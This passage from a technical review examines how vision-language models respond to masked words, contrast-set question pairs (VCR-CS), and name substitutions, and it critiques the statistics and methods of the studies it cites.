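| Q→A | R2C | 63.8 | 51.8 | 65.9 | 67.5 | 49.8 |
| Q→A | HGL | 69.4 | 51.8 | 68.4 | 71.5 | 54.5 |
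| Q→A | TAB-VCR | 69.9 | 49.6 | 65.1 | 69.7 | 54.9 |
| Q→A | B2T2 | 68.5 | 51.0 | 75.0 | 80.4 | 37.0 |
| QA→R | R2C | 67.2 | 31.3 | 44.5 | 55.3 | 47.0 |
| QA→R | HGL | 70.6 | 33.7 | 48.8 | 60.2 | 51.6 |
| QA→R | TAB-VCR | 72.2 | 32.6 | 44.5 | 55.7 | 53.9 |
| QA→R | B2T2 | 68.5 | 28.1 | 37.6 | 54.5 | 34.7 |

R2C, HGL and TAB-VCR lost 14 or 15 points on Q→A and 18 to 20 on QA→R when tested on AdvTop-1. B2T2 lost over 30 points on both tasks.

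B2T2 may be no more fragile than the other three models. The masks were chosen for their effect on another copy of B2T2 with different starting weights, and two copies of one design trained on the same data will tend to rely on the same words. A search run on R2C would presumably find masks that hurt R2C's performance more, so the table can't be used to rank the models by fragility.

Ye and Kovashka argue that losing one word out of eight or sixteen shouldn't matter this much unless the models "base their decisions on single tokens". The KeepTop-1 results on QA→R are evidence against this. With only the top-ranked word left in each rationale, the models scored between 28% and 34%, not far above the 25% for guessing. They should have done much better if one word were enough for a decision. The top-ranked word seems to matter mainly in combination with the others.

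The large falls on AdvTop-1 also have a simpler explanation. The search tries masking every word and keeps the one that does the most damage, and it does this in all four options at once. This will produce a much larger fall than masking typical words.

### Which words the search hid

Ye and Kovashka list the 20 words that the search masked most often. These are some of them:

| Word | Share of all masks | How often the search masked it when it appeared |
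|---|---|---|
| person tag | 25.7% | 27.8% |
| full stop | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| he | 2.5% | 12.1% |
| is | 1.6% | 2.8% |
| they | 1.5% | 11.7% |
| not | 1.3% | 24.4% |
| she | 1.2% | 12.9% |
| yes | 0.9% | 22.5% |
| the | 0.8% | 3.0% |
| going | 0.6% | 14.1% |
| feeling | 0.6% | 22.3% |

Ye and Kovashka conclude that the search mostly attacks repeated words, pronouns and tenses, and that the models rely on "trivial, content-free hints". The last column only partly supports this. In an answer of average length, a mask placed at random would hit any given word about 13% of the time, or less often if the figures also cover rationales, which are longer. The search masked person tags at about twice the 13% rate, so they do stand out. But it masked "he", "she" and "they" about as often as chance would, and "is" and "the" far less, so these words are high on the list because they are common.

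Calling a person tag "content-free" also seems wrong. When a question is about [2], the tag shows whether an option is about the right person. A model that loses accuracy when the tag is masked may have been matching tags between question and answer or keeping track of who is who, and masking has the same effect in both cases.

The 20 words account for only 45% of the masks. Most of the rest presumably fell on ordinary nouns, verbs and adjectives, like "carriage" and "drunk" in the two published items. In val-270 the search also hid "restaurant" in the distractor "[1,2] do not like the restaurant", and R2C then chose that option. Ye and Kovashka say R2C had relied too much on the mismatch between "restaurant" and the image. But rejecting an option because the picture doesn't show a restaurant is a sensible use of the picture, so a damaging mask can hide good evidence as well as a shortcut.

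### Why three words can beat the full answer

With three words per option, R2C scored 65.9% on Q→A, higher than its 63.8% with full answers. With five words, B2T2 rose from 68.5% to 80.4%. Ye and Kovashka take this as further evidence that the models choose answers based on very little information.

However, the search used the correct answers to choose the words, according to a footnote in the paper. In val-54, the KeepTop-1 options would read "[2]", "carriage", "[1]" and "going", with everything else masked. Someone who saw only these words and the question "Where is [2] going?" would have a good reason to pick the first option. The search relied on the correct answer both to keep the tag that supports it and to keep the tag that counts against one of the wrong answers.

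Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, prove that this can happen even to an ideal predictor. Let $x$ be the full input, $y$ the true label and $x_S$ the part of the input that a method keeps after looking at $y$. Then there are cases where

$$\mathbb{E}[\log F(y \mid x_S)] > \mathbb{E}[\log F(y \mid x)]$$

where $F$ is the true probability of the label. The selected part predicts the label better than the whole does, because the method has thrown away the evidence against it. Their example is a hospital note that says a patient "denies chest pain". The full note might imply a 55% chance that the patient will return to hospital. Without "denies", the chance could look like 80%.

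Jethani and colleagues also prove that a method that doesn't use the label can't produce this advantage on average. Ye and Kovashka could therefore have ranked the words by their effect on whichever option the model scored highest. That would overstate the model's confidence in its choice in some cases, but it wouldn't add information about the right answer.

Another of Ye and Kovashka's results suggests that the leak is large. A B2T2 trained on items masked by the same search scored 81.4% on AdvTop-1 but only 64.4% on full text. AdvTop-1 has fewer words than the full text, so the extra accuracy almost certainly came from the positions of the masks.

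The KeepTop scores on Q→A are therefore an upper limit on how much a few words can help these models, but the table doesn't show how much lower the true figure is.

### Hiding people, questions and videos

Kim and colleagues ran a blunter test as a pilot for VCR-CS, their dataset of questions with the person changed. They masked every person tag in the question and all the options. "Did [PERSON1] cause all this destruction?" became "Did [MASK] cause all this destruction?", and the correct answer became "No, [MASK] appears to have had no role." Several models with large-scale pre-training, including UNITER and VILLA, still scored above 40%.

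Without person tags, a model that needs to know whom a question is about can still score above the roughly 25% that Kim and colleagues expected. It still has the picture and most of the words, and many distractors are wrong no matter who the question is about. Wang and colleagues' RoBERTa scored over 50% from the options alone, so a score of 40% without the tags isn't surprising and doesn't show that the models ignore them when they have them.

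A model near the 40% mark would have lost a great deal of accuracy, whereas UNITER lost only about six points on Q→A when Li and colleagues deleted the tags. The items were different, but the masks themselves may have caused some of the drop.

Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, hid larger parts of the input from six video models. One test used 50 questions from EgoSchema, a set of five-option questions about first-person videos. LLaVA-Video scored 72% with the full input, 46% without the video and 76% without the question. VideoLLaMA3 scored 70%, 44% and 64% in the same conditions. LLaVA-Video's gain without the question amounts to only two of the 50 questions, but both models could evidently answer most questions by picking the option that best described the video, without seeing the question.

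Pollard and Wray also measured the importance of single words in a way that avoids a weakness of AdvTop-1. If two words give the same clue, masking either of them may do nothing, and both will look unimportant. A Shapley value deals with this by averaging over many combinations:

$$\varphi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \bigl[r(P_i \cup \{i\}) - r(P_i)\bigr]$$

The Shapley value of word $i$ is the average amount by which adding it changes $r$, the model's score for an option. The average is taken over every possible order of adding the $n$ words and video frames one at a time, and $P_i$ is the set of those added before word $i$. There are far too many orders to try, so Pollard and Wray estimated the value from 5,000 combinations per question.

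In one EgoSchema question, the words "hat", "chair", "table" and "fence" appeared only in wrong options, and each raised VideoLLaMA3's score for the right option. "Bamboo strips", which appeared in every option, lowered that score. The model seems to have used the differences between the options to choose, as a good test-taker would.

### Masked text is unlike training text

A model that has never trained on masked answers may fail on them just because they look unfamiliar. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives the example of a BERT model that is trained to label single words as positive or negative and then given [MASK] in place of the word. The model must still output a label, but no training example showed it which label to give [MASK], so the output will depend on arbitrary factors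 such as the random starting weights.

As Hase and colleagues point out, the mask did cause the change in the output. But the size of the change may be partly accidental, even though people read it as a measure of how much the model had learned to rely on the word.

This objection is much stronger against KeepTop than against AdvTop-1. BERT's original training usually masks about 15% of words, and AdvTop-1 masks about 13% of an average answer. KeepTop-1 masks about 87% of an answer and 94% of a rationale. But even a few masks could be a problem, because later training on unmasked text may weaken a model's ability to handle them.

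The kind of mask matters too. Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from the input of BERT and RoBERTa. Using [MASK], as Ye and Kovashka did, was one of the two least harmful. Replacing a word's representation with zeros lowered scores by up to 10 points more.

One way to answer the objection is to compare the chosen masks with random ones. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, define an important word as one that hurts performance more when masked than a random word does. Mudrakarta and colleagues' "tell me" served as a similar control in 2018. Ye and Kovashka report no such control, though masking one random word in each option would have been easy. If R2C had lost five points that way, only nine of the 14 points it lost with the chosen masks would have come from the choice of words.

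The other response is to train models on masked inputs. Hase and colleagues added a heavily masked copy of each example to the training data. This lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.7 points on average but raised accuracy on inputs with missing words by up to 22.9 points. Madsen and colleagues left half of each training batch unmasked and masked between 0% and 100% of the words in the rest. They found no loss of ordinary accuracy across 16 datasets. They also used a statistical test to compare a model's internal activations on masked test inputs with those on familiar inputs. After this training, the test no longer flagged masked inputs as unusual, with few exceptions.

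Hase and colleagues' results suggest how much of the drop after masking can depend on a model's unfamiliarity with masks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, they used random search to find the words whose removal most reduced a model's confidence in its answer. Confidence fell by an average of 55.8 points for ordinary models and 31.6 points for models familiar with masks.

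They also searched for small sets of words that, on their own, would keep the model confident, much like KeepTop. On SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, ordinary models were on average 1.5 points *more* confident with the selected words than with the full text. Models that were used to masks were 15.4 points less confident. The search used the model's prediction, not the correct label, so a leaked label may not be the only reason R2C did so well with three words.

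The evidence for VCR itself is only indirect. A B2T2 model trained with 5% of answer words masked scored 48.8% on AdvTop-1, compared with 37.0% for the ordinary version. It may have done better because it had seen masks in training or because it relied less on any one word. It also had an advantage because the masks were chosen using an ordinarily trained model.

### Removing and adding cues in newer models

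*PragMatch* (Mukhametsharip, Demberg and Suresh, 2026) avoids the [MASK] problem in part of its test by adding words instead of masking them. The benchmark asks whether a caption is sarcastic about an image. Each of its 1,000 images has a sarcastic caption from social media, a literal description, and a mismatched caption that describes a similar but different image. The mismatched caption conflicts with the picture but isn't sarcastic, so the right answer is "no".

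They added three kinds of cue to the mismatched captions. One was a word such as "lol" or "ironic". Another was social-media styling such as hashtags. The third was a false claim about the picture, such as "Visible text in the image says: 'Yeah, right.'" The table gives the percentage of mismatched captions that each model correctly called not sarcastic:

| Model | No cue added | Word | Styling | False claim |
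|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 85.9 | 40.4 | 50.7 | 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 99.3 | 78.9 | 88.3 | 76.1 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 98.0 | 91.0 | 94.7 | 89.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 86.3 | 23.9 | 84.2 | 63.5 |

InternVL2.5 answered "no" to almost everything and recognised only 7.7% of the sarcastic captions, which undermines its apparent lead in robustness. Qwen3-VL recognised 86.6% of them, so it could do the task, yet a word like "lol" cut its accuracy on mismatched captions by 62 points. The styling lowered it by only two points. This is an accidental control, because it shows that editing the caption wasn't enough by itself to make Qwen3-VL fail.

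The results for false claims are harder to interpret, because a model that accepts a false caption about the picture could still be reasoning well from it. Mukhametsharip and colleagues acknowledge that this cue tests whether a model checks the image.

Unlike Ye and Kovashka, they also had people check the edits. Three annotators looked at 150 altered captions, and for 94% of them, a majority thought the right answer had stayed the same.

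Prompting the models to reason step by step didn't reliably help. With that prompt, LLaVA's accuracy on mismatched captions fell from 29.9% to an average of 1.4% after the additions, while Qwen2.5-VL's rose from 61.5% to 77.6%. That rise is hard to explain if the cues simply make captions look sarcastic.

Removing the same kinds of cue from sarcastic captions lowered accuracy much less. Qwen3-VL fell from 87.4% to 82.0% and LLaVA from 90.2% to 88.2%, although only 19 captions contained a word like "lol" to remove. The captions presumably had other features that marked them as sarcastic, so the models could still answer correctly without one cue. A test that only removed cues would have made LLaVA seem almost unaffected by cues that could cut its accuracy by half or more when added.

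## Changing the person asked about so that the right answer changes

Detecting a model that ignores person tags requires a test in which changing the tag changes the right answer. Edits that leave the right answer the same can't detect it.

Kim and colleagues built such a test, VCR-CS (Visual Commonsense Reasoning-Contrast Sets), from 159 pairs of questions. The questions in each pair share a picture and four answer options, but they are about different people and have different right answers. A model that reads every tag as the word "person" receives the same input twice, so it gives the same answer twice and can never get both questions right.

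The idea comes from *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), which slightly edited items in ten existing datasets so that the right answer changed. In one of these, NLVR2, the task is to judge whether a sentence about two photos is true. A typical edit changed "two" dogs to "three". The model LXMERT scored 76.4% on the original test and 61.1% on the edited items, and it got every version of an item right only 30.1% of the time.

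### Building the pairs

Kim and colleagues started from VCR's validation questions. They left out questions with object tags, all "why" and "where" questions, and images with fewer than two or more than 15 detected people. They say only that "why" and "where" questions are unsuitable. The reason is probably that "Why is [person2] in such a rush?" makes no sense when asked about someone sitting still, while "where" questions often have the same answer for everyone in a picture. Leaving out "why" questions excludes a large part of VCR.

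Two of the authors then replaced the person in each question by hand. They chose someone else in the picture who was doing or intending something different, so that one of the three distractors became the right answer.

Their main example asks "Do you think [PERSON5] will sit down on chair?" and then asks the same about [PERSON1]:

| Option | Asked about [PERSON5] | Asked about [PERSON1] |
|---|---|---|
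| No, she would walk around it. | wrong | wrong |
| Yes, if she doesn't dance, she will sit soon. | right | wrong |
| No, she won't. | wrong | right |
| Yes, [PERSON5] will put her glove back on... | wrong | wrong |

Matching tags doesn't help here because the only option that names [PERSON5] is wrong for both questions, and no option names [PERSON1]. The model has to find the right woman in the picture and judge what she is about to do.

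Five crowd workers answered each question, and the majority answer became the correct one, even if VCR's own label was different. Kim and colleagues don't report how often that happened. They measured agreement between the workers with Fleiss's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar P - \bar P_e}{1 - \bar P_e}$$

$\bar P$ is how often two workers agreed, and $\bar P_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa was 0.64, which is "substantial" on the usual scale, but the right answer was evidently not always obvious. If the answers were spread evenly over the four options, chance agreement would be 25%, and two workers would have agreed about 73% of the time.

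The 159 pairs use 143 images from 16 films, while VCR's validation set covers 244 films.

### Two ways to score a pair

Consistency is the share of pairs in which the model gets both questions right:

$$\text{Consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\bigl[y_o^i = g_o^i \ \wedge\ y_p^i = g_p^i\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs, $y_o^i$ and $y_p^i$ are the model's answers to the original and altered questions in pair $i$, and $g_o^i$ and $g_p^i$ are the right answers.

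Sensitivity looks only at pairs in which the model changed its answer, and is the share of those in which both answers were right:

$$\text{Sensitivity} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}\bigl[y_o^i = g_o^i \ \wedge\ y_p^i = g_p^i\bigr]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}\bigl[y_o^i \neq y_p^i\bigr]}$$

(The formula in the paper divides separately for each pair, which would mean dividing by zero whenever a model repeated its answer. The version here follows the paper's description in words and fits nearly all its results.)

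Suppose a model answers five pairs like this:

| Pair | Right answers | Model's answers | Both right? | Changed its answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, then C | A, then C | yes | yes |
| 2 | B, then D | B, then B | no | no |
| 3 | C, then A | C, then C | no | no |
| 4 | D, then B | D, then A | no | yes |
| 5 | A, then B | C, then B | no | yes |

The model gets four of the five original questions right (80%) and two of the altered ones (40%). It gets both questions right in only one of the five pairs, so its consistency is 20%. It changes its answer in three pairs, including that one, so its sensitivity is one in three, or 33%.

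Sensitivity can be misleading on its own. If the model had changed its answer only in pair 1, its sensitivity would have been 100%, even though it would have given the same answer despite the change of person in the other four pairs. Dividing consistency by sensitivity gives the share of pairs in which the model changed its answer, which here is 20% divided by 33%, or 60%.

### How the models did

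Kim and colleagues tested six models released between 2019 and 2022, all trained on VCR. They also tested PINT, a version of VILLA that they had trained to link tags to people. These are the results, in per cent:

| Model | Original | Altered | Change | Consistency | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLBERT | 62.89 | 41.50 | −21.39 | 21.38 | 50.75 |
| UNITER | 61.84 | 43.42 | −18.42 | 19.74 | 46.88 |
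| VILLA | 61.18 | 42.76 | −18.42 | 20.39 | 47.69 |
| VL-BART | 70.44 | 38.99 | −31.45 | 24.52 | 59.09 |
| VL-T5 | 69.18 | 42.13 | −27.05 | 23.89 | 49.35 |
| MERLOT-Reserve | 69.18 | 39.62 | −29.56 | 24.52 | 38.36 |
| PINT | 61.84 | 46.71 | −15.13 | 25.66 | 58.21 |
| Humans | 91.64 | 92.40 | +0.75 | 87.84 | 93.78 |

Every model did much worse on the altered questions than on the originals, while people did about equally well on both. MERLOT-Reserve, the best of the six on ordinary VCR, fell from 69.18% to 39.62%. The three models that scored around 70% on the original questions did no better than the others when the person changed.

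A model that ignores tags would repeat its original answers, and each right answer to an original question is a wrong answer to the altered one. If it scored 69% on the original questions, it could score at most 31% on the altered ones, and it would score about 10% if its mistakes were spread evenly over the distractors. Altered scores should be compared with these figures, rather than the 25% expected from guessing, to test whether a model ignores tags. MERLOT-Reserve's 39.62% is a poor score, but it is too high for a model that ignored the tags completely.

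The original questions were also harder than ordinary VCR questions. VILLA scores 74.84% on VCR's whole validation set but only 61.18% on the originals in VCR-CS. One likely reason is that Kim and colleagues chose questions with a distractor that is true of somebody else in the picture, which can mislead a model that is unsure who is who. If so, the models were already losing points to this weakness before anyone changed a tag, and the fall between the two columns understates the problem. The labels that the crowd workers overruled may also have contributed to the lower score.

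### Repeating the same answer

If a model has 63% accuracy on one set of questions and 42% on another, and its successes on the two sets are unrelated, it should get both questions right in about 26% of pairs, the product of the two accuracies. A model that tends to repeat its answer should get fewer pairs right, because a repeated answer can't be right both times.

The table compares the product with the actual consistency, as percentages. It also shows how often each model gave the same answer to both questions, calculated from consistency and sensitivity.

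| Model | Product of accuracies | Consistency | Same answer to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViLBERT | 26.1 | 21.4 | 58 |
| UNITER | 26.9 | 19.7 | 58 |
| VILLA | 26.2 | 20.4 | 57 |
| VL-BART | 27.5 | 24.5 | 58 |
| VL-T5 | 29.1 | 23.9 | 52 |
| MERLOT-Reserve | 27.4 | 24.5 | unclear |
| PINT | 28.9 | 25.7 | 56 |
| Humans | 84.7 | 87.8 | 6 |

For all seven models, the share of pairs with both answers right is below the product of the accuracies on the original and altered questions. ViLBERT's percentages correspond to 100 right answers on the 159 original questions, 66 on the altered ones and 34 pairs with both right. It gave the same answer to both questions in 92 pairs, although the right answer changed in every pair.

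Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, give a way to judge whether a shortfall like this could be chance. They ask how often an equally accurate model would get exactly $c$ of $n$ pairs right if its $a$ right answers fell at random among the $2n$ questions:

$$P(c \mid a) = \frac{\binom{n}{c}\binom{n-c}{a-2c}\,2^{\,a-2c}}{\binom{2n}{a}}$$

The numerator counts the ways to choose the $c$ complete pairs and then place the remaining right answers one to a pair. The denominator counts all the ways to place $a$ right answers. Placing ViLBERT's 166 right answers at random would give about 43 complete pairs on average, and the chance of 34 or fewer is below 1%. The formula treats both halves of the test as equally hard, which they clearly weren't. Allowing for this lowers the average to about 41.5 pairs and raises the chance of 34 or fewer to about 1%.

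UNITER, VILLA and VL-T5 have larger shortfalls than ViLBERT. The other three models are each only about five pairs short, and chance could explain any one of those shortfalls. Because all the models answered the same questions, seven results in the same direction are weaker evidence than seven separate experiments would be.

Johnson and Marasović also warn that real questions differ in difficulty. This usually raises consistency, because a dark or crowded picture makes both questions in a pair harder, so mistakes tend to fall in the same pairs. This probably helps explain why people scored above the product. The models presumably had trouble with some pictures too, but their tendency to repeat answers outweighed this effect.

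Gardner and colleagues tested a program that works out the grammar of sentences, and it shows the same pattern. The phrase starting with "with" belongs to "talks" in "They demanded talks with local US commanders", but to "demanded" in "They demanded talks with great urgency". The program got 64.7% of the original sentences and 46.0% of the altered ones right, but it got both versions right only 17.3% of the time. That figure would be about 30% if its results on the two versions were independent. Gardner and colleagues think the program had a fixed bias toward one of the two words and rarely used the rest of the phrase.

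### Other reasons for repeating an answer

A model may repeat its answer because it can't tell two people apart, but the wording of the options could have the same effect. This is because the new right answer was originally a distractor taken from another scene, while the old one was written for this question.

The chair example shows how this could matter. The original answer, "Yes, if she doesn't dance, she will sit soon", repeats "sit" from the question, while the new answer, "No, she won't", would suit thousands of questions. A model that favors options with words from the question would tend to choose the original answer whichever woman the question named. "No, she would walk around it" also reasonably describes someone who isn't going to sit down, so the altered question has a stronger distractor than the original.

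People handled the altered questions well, so the new answers can't be badly wrong. But a person who knows which woman the question is about can accept a slightly awkward answer, while a model that relies partly on wording may not. Kim and colleagues could have separated the effect of wording from a failure of grounding by reporting how many words each right answer shares with its question. If models still failed when this number was the same for the old and new answers, the case for a failure of grounding would be much stronger.

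Changing an answer doesn't prove grounding either. A model that treats tags as names can respond to a change in the question without matching the tags to people in the picture. If ViLBERT had switched to one of the other three options at random, its sensitivity would have been about 21%, a third of its accuracy on the original questions. Its actual sensitivity was 50.75%, so something guided it toward the right answers. This could have been the picture or a tag shared by the altered question and its right answer.

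A model that only matches tags could therefore pass VCR-CS. Running the same pairs without the images would show how often this happens, but Kim and colleagues report no such test. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for all contrast sets, which can show that a model is failing but can't confirm that it has the ability being tested, because nobody can write every possible variation.

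The results also seem to conflict with the experiment by Li and colleagues, in which random tags made almost no difference to UNITER and VILLA. In VCR-CS, the same two models changed their answers in more than 40% of pairs. The choice of questions may explain much of the difference. In ordinary VCR, the right answer is often the only one that fits the picture, so a wrong tag has little effect. Kim and colleagues selected questions whose right answer depends on the person asked about. They also changed the tag only in the question, which can create or remove a match with the options.

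### A small sample and some figures that don't fit

With 159 pairs, the models' percentages have a margin of error of about six to eight points. The falls in accuracy are much too large to be due to chance. MERLOT-Reserve, for example, got only the original question right in 71 pairs and only the altered one right in 24. But the models' consistency scores are all between 19.7% and 25.7%, which is too narrow a range to rank them, and PINT's lead over VILLA comes from eight pairs.

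Kim and colleagues defend the size of the set by showing that UNITER's and VILLA's scores stabilized after about 100 pairs. This isn't a good argument, because a running average always stabilizes as the count grows. By the hundredth pair, one more answer can move it by at most a point. A different set of 159 pairs could still have given a noticeably different result, particularly since the pairs used come from only 16 films.

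The percentages for UNITER, VILLA and PINT seem to come from 152 pairs instead of 159. The paper doesn't mention this, but the arithmetic suggests it. UNITER's 61.84% on the originals is 94 out of 152, while the closest possible scores with 159 pairs are 61.64% and 62.26%. PINT is based on VILLA, so perhaps shared code dropped seven pairs. The missing pairs could change these models' scores by about four points at most, which wouldn't affect the main result.

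MERLOT-Reserve's sensitivity of 38.36% looks like a mistake, because no whole number of changed answers gives both that figure and the model's consistency. The figure equals 61 out of 159, so it may be the share of *all* pairs in which the model changed its answer. Its sensitivity would then be 39 out of 61, or 64%, the highest among the models instead of the lowest.

The paper is also inconsistent about its human test. It gives the number of pairs that workers answered as 79 in one passage and 40 in another, the improvement on the altered questions as either 0.75 or 1.3 points, and sensitivity as either 93.78% or 93.1%. Kim and colleagues say they counted a question as right only if a majority of five workers got it right. But the published percentages fit 395 separate answers (79 times five), and most of them don't fit 79 majority votes.

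If single workers were right 92% of the time, two of them should have agreed on about 85% of questions, more than the 73% that a kappa of 0.64 implies. Kim and colleagues may have calculated kappa before dropping some unclear pairs, or the second group of workers may have been more careful.

The workers probably also had an advantage over the models. Each task contained ten whole pairs, so a worker could see both versions of a question and notice that only the person had changed, whereas a model answers each question separately. This may have raised the human consistency score somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 60 points.

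### The same idea in newer tests

The models in Kim and colleagues' study are now old, but researchers still use pairs of questions with different right answers. *Seeking in Space* (2026) tests models on directions from a given position. Each pair of questions swaps the viewer's position with the object the viewer faces, so the right answers are mirror images. When proprietary models had to explore the scene themselves, their answers were not mirror images in 10% to 37% of pairs. Small open models failed in 75% or more of pairs, about as often as random guessing would.

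These rates show that some current models have trouble keeping track when two things in a question swap roles and nothing else changes. The rates aren't directly comparable with consistency in VCR-CS, because two wrong answers can still mirror each other and pass.

The tendency to repeat answers may be weaker in newer models, at least when the image changes rather than the question. In *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer*, Sun, Ji and colleagues (2026) edited images so that a previously wrong answer option became correct. Kimi-K3 answered both versions correctly in 50.0% of pairs, close to the 51.1% expected from its accuracies on the two versions.

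## Replacing or adding names

A tag such as [person2] only points to someone in the picture, while a name also carries other information. "Mary" suggests a woman, and "Tom Cruise" brings in whatever a model has stored about the actor. Even the gender-neutral names that BERT received in place of VCR's tags, such as "Casey" and "Riley", suggest an English speaker, which a number doesn't.

A name can therefore affect a model's answer by identifying a person, suggesting traits, or calling up stored facts. Any of these could explain a change in the model's score after a name edit.

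### Irrelevant names in text puzzles

Researchers first studied name changes in puzzles without pictures. *The Sensitivity of Language Models and Humans to Winograd Schema Perturbations* (Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2020) altered puzzles such as "Paul tried to call George on the phone, but he wasn't successful", in which the reader must work out who "he" is. The edits included replacing names and nouns, changing men to women, and turning one person into several. Changes of gender, number and wording affected the models more than they affected people given the same puzzles, so the effect on the models can't be due only to the sentences becoming harder.

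Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, treated the same idea as a statistical hypothesis. One of their puzzles is based on a famous question that asks whether Linda, a former activist, is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller and a feminist. Being a bank teller can't be less likely than being both, whatever her name is. The null hypothesis is that a model reasons, so changing "Linda" to "Bob" should not affect how often it answers correctly. Jiang and colleagues concluded that most of the models they tested relied heavily on familiar wording.

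McNemar's test is the standard way to compare paired answers like these. It ignores puzzles on which the model was right both times or wrong both times:

$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

Here $b$ is the number of puzzles that the model got right only with the original name, and $c$ is the number it got right only with the new one. Suppose that out of 500 puzzles, $b$ is 60 and $c$ is 40. Accuracy falls by only four points, and $z$ is 2.0, just enough for the usual 5% threshold. But changing the name changed whether the model was right on 100 puzzles, a fifth of the total. If $b$ and $c$ were both 50, accuracy would stay the same and $z$ would be 0, even though the name change would still affect 100 puzzles.

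### Naming the subject of an altered picture

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, tested names with pictures. They altered images of familiar things so that the usual count was wrong, such as by giving a puma a fifth leg, adding a fourth stripe to an Adidas shoe, or removing a piece from a chessboard. Five leading models of the time answered every question about the unaltered images correctly but averaged 17.05% accuracy on the altered ones. About 76% of their answers matched what prior knowledge or the surrounding pattern would suggest, such as four legs for the puma.

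The questions originally avoided names. In a follow-up with two of the models, "the left shoe" became "the left Nike shoe" and "this puzzle" became "this Sudoku puzzle". Average accuracy fell by 4.75 points, from 18.42% to 13.67%, and the share of expected but wrong answers rose by 5.32 points. The table shows accuracy in per cent without and with the name:

| Altered images | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | o4-mini |
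|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.2 → 0.2 |
| Logos | 2.7 → 2.0 | 9.3 → 8.1 |
| Flags | 13.8 → 9.6 | 14.6 → 5.4 |
| Chess pieces | 9.0 → 2.4 | 44.1 → 15.6 |
| Game boards | 1.8 → 1.8 | 4.8 → 0.0 |
| Optical illusions | 54.3 → 49.9 | 51.3 → 50.0 |
| Patterned grids | 34.5 → 33.6 | 17.6 → 12.8 |
| Mean | 16.6 → 14.2 | 20.3 → 13.2 |

Chess pieces account for more than half of the average fall. The percentages correspond to 288 chess answers per model. With the name in the question, o4-mini's right answers fell from 127 to 45, and it gave the usual number 243 times, up from 156. Nearly every right answer it lost seems to have become the usual number, as one would expect if naming the game made the model recall a stored fact.

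The evidence from the other images is weaker. Both models already scored at or near zero on animals, so their accuracy could hardly fall. The patterned grids, in which one cell breaks the pattern of the others, serve as an accidental control. Vo, Dang and colleagues invented these grids, so the models have no memorised count for a name to trigger. Accuracy on them still fell by an average of 2.8 points, about as much as on optical illusions and more than on game boards or logos. Changed wording alone might explain falls of this size. Only the falls on flags and chess pieces were clearly larger.

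Printing the name above the picture had a similar effect, lowering average accuracy across the five models by 4.49 points. The reasoning models o3 and o4-mini lost about 6.5 points each and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 4.0, while the two models that don't reason before answering lost less than three. Printing an irrelevant word in the same place would show how much of the drop comes from the name.

### Why CounterCount found no effect

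*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) made the opposite edit, replacing specific names in questions with general ones. Its dataset has 554 pairs of images, one ordinary and one with an unusual count, such as a parrot with four legs. Sixteen models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones, where people scored 97.5%. The edit changed questions such as "How many legs does this parrot have?" to "How many legs does this animal have?" On altered images, this hardly changed the models' average accuracy or the share of answers giving the usual count.

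The question format probably doesn't explain why the results differ. Vo, Dang and colleagues asked models to supply a number, and CounterCount found no effect from names with either open-ended or multiple-choice questions.

The choice of images may explain most of the apparent conflict between the two studies. CounterCount has no category for chess pieces, where the name had by far its largest effect in the earlier study. The two datasets share animals, flags and logos. If naming lowered accuracy on CounterCount's 35 flag pairs and 31 logo pairs by as much as it did in 2025, and had no effect on anything else, overall accuracy would fall by only about half a point, which would be easy to miss.

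CounterCount is also better evidence on animals. The 2025 models almost always gave the usual number of legs, so a name could hardly make them worse. The models in CounterCount got about half of the altered images right, which left plenty of room for a name to lower their accuracy.

The kind of alteration could also matter. In CounterCount, models gave the usual count 64–67% of the time when a part was missing, but 22–36% of the time when there were extra parts. The altered chessboards had a piece missing or replaced. A full board also has 32 pieces, many more than a parrot has legs, and when counting is hard, a model may be more likely to rely on a fact associated with the name.

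Another possible explanation is reasoning, which Alzahrani and colleagues turned off for the name comparison. In the 2025 study, o4-mini, which reasons before answering, lost about three times as much accuracy as Sonnet 3.7. A reasoning model might use the name to recall the usual number instead of counting. But when Alzahrani and colleagues turned reasoning on for four models, accuracy on altered images rose by an average of 3.8 points in the multiple-choice version, even with the subject named. So reasoning doesn't make named questions harder in general. Running the same questions with and without names, each with reasoning on and off, would show whether the two interact.

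CounterCount's averages might also hide effects that cancel out, as in the example where $b$ and $c$ were both 50. Removing the name could help with some models or images and hurt with others. Results for each model and category would show whether this happened.

The unchanged scores suggest that the name adds little when the model can already recognise the subject in the picture. Alzahrani and colleagues go further and conclude that the models' prior knowledge doesn't come from language alone and must come from the vision side. But the language part of the model could still supply the usual count once the model has recognised the subject. A test by Vo, Dang and colleagues gives some support to this explanation. They trained a simple classifier on the image features that a small model, LLaVA-OneVision, passes to its language part. The classifier distinguished four-legged from five-legged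 animals 95.26% of the time, so the features contained the information needed to count correctly. The full model didn't use it, scoring only 49.71% and nearly always answering "four".

### Rewording without changing the meaning

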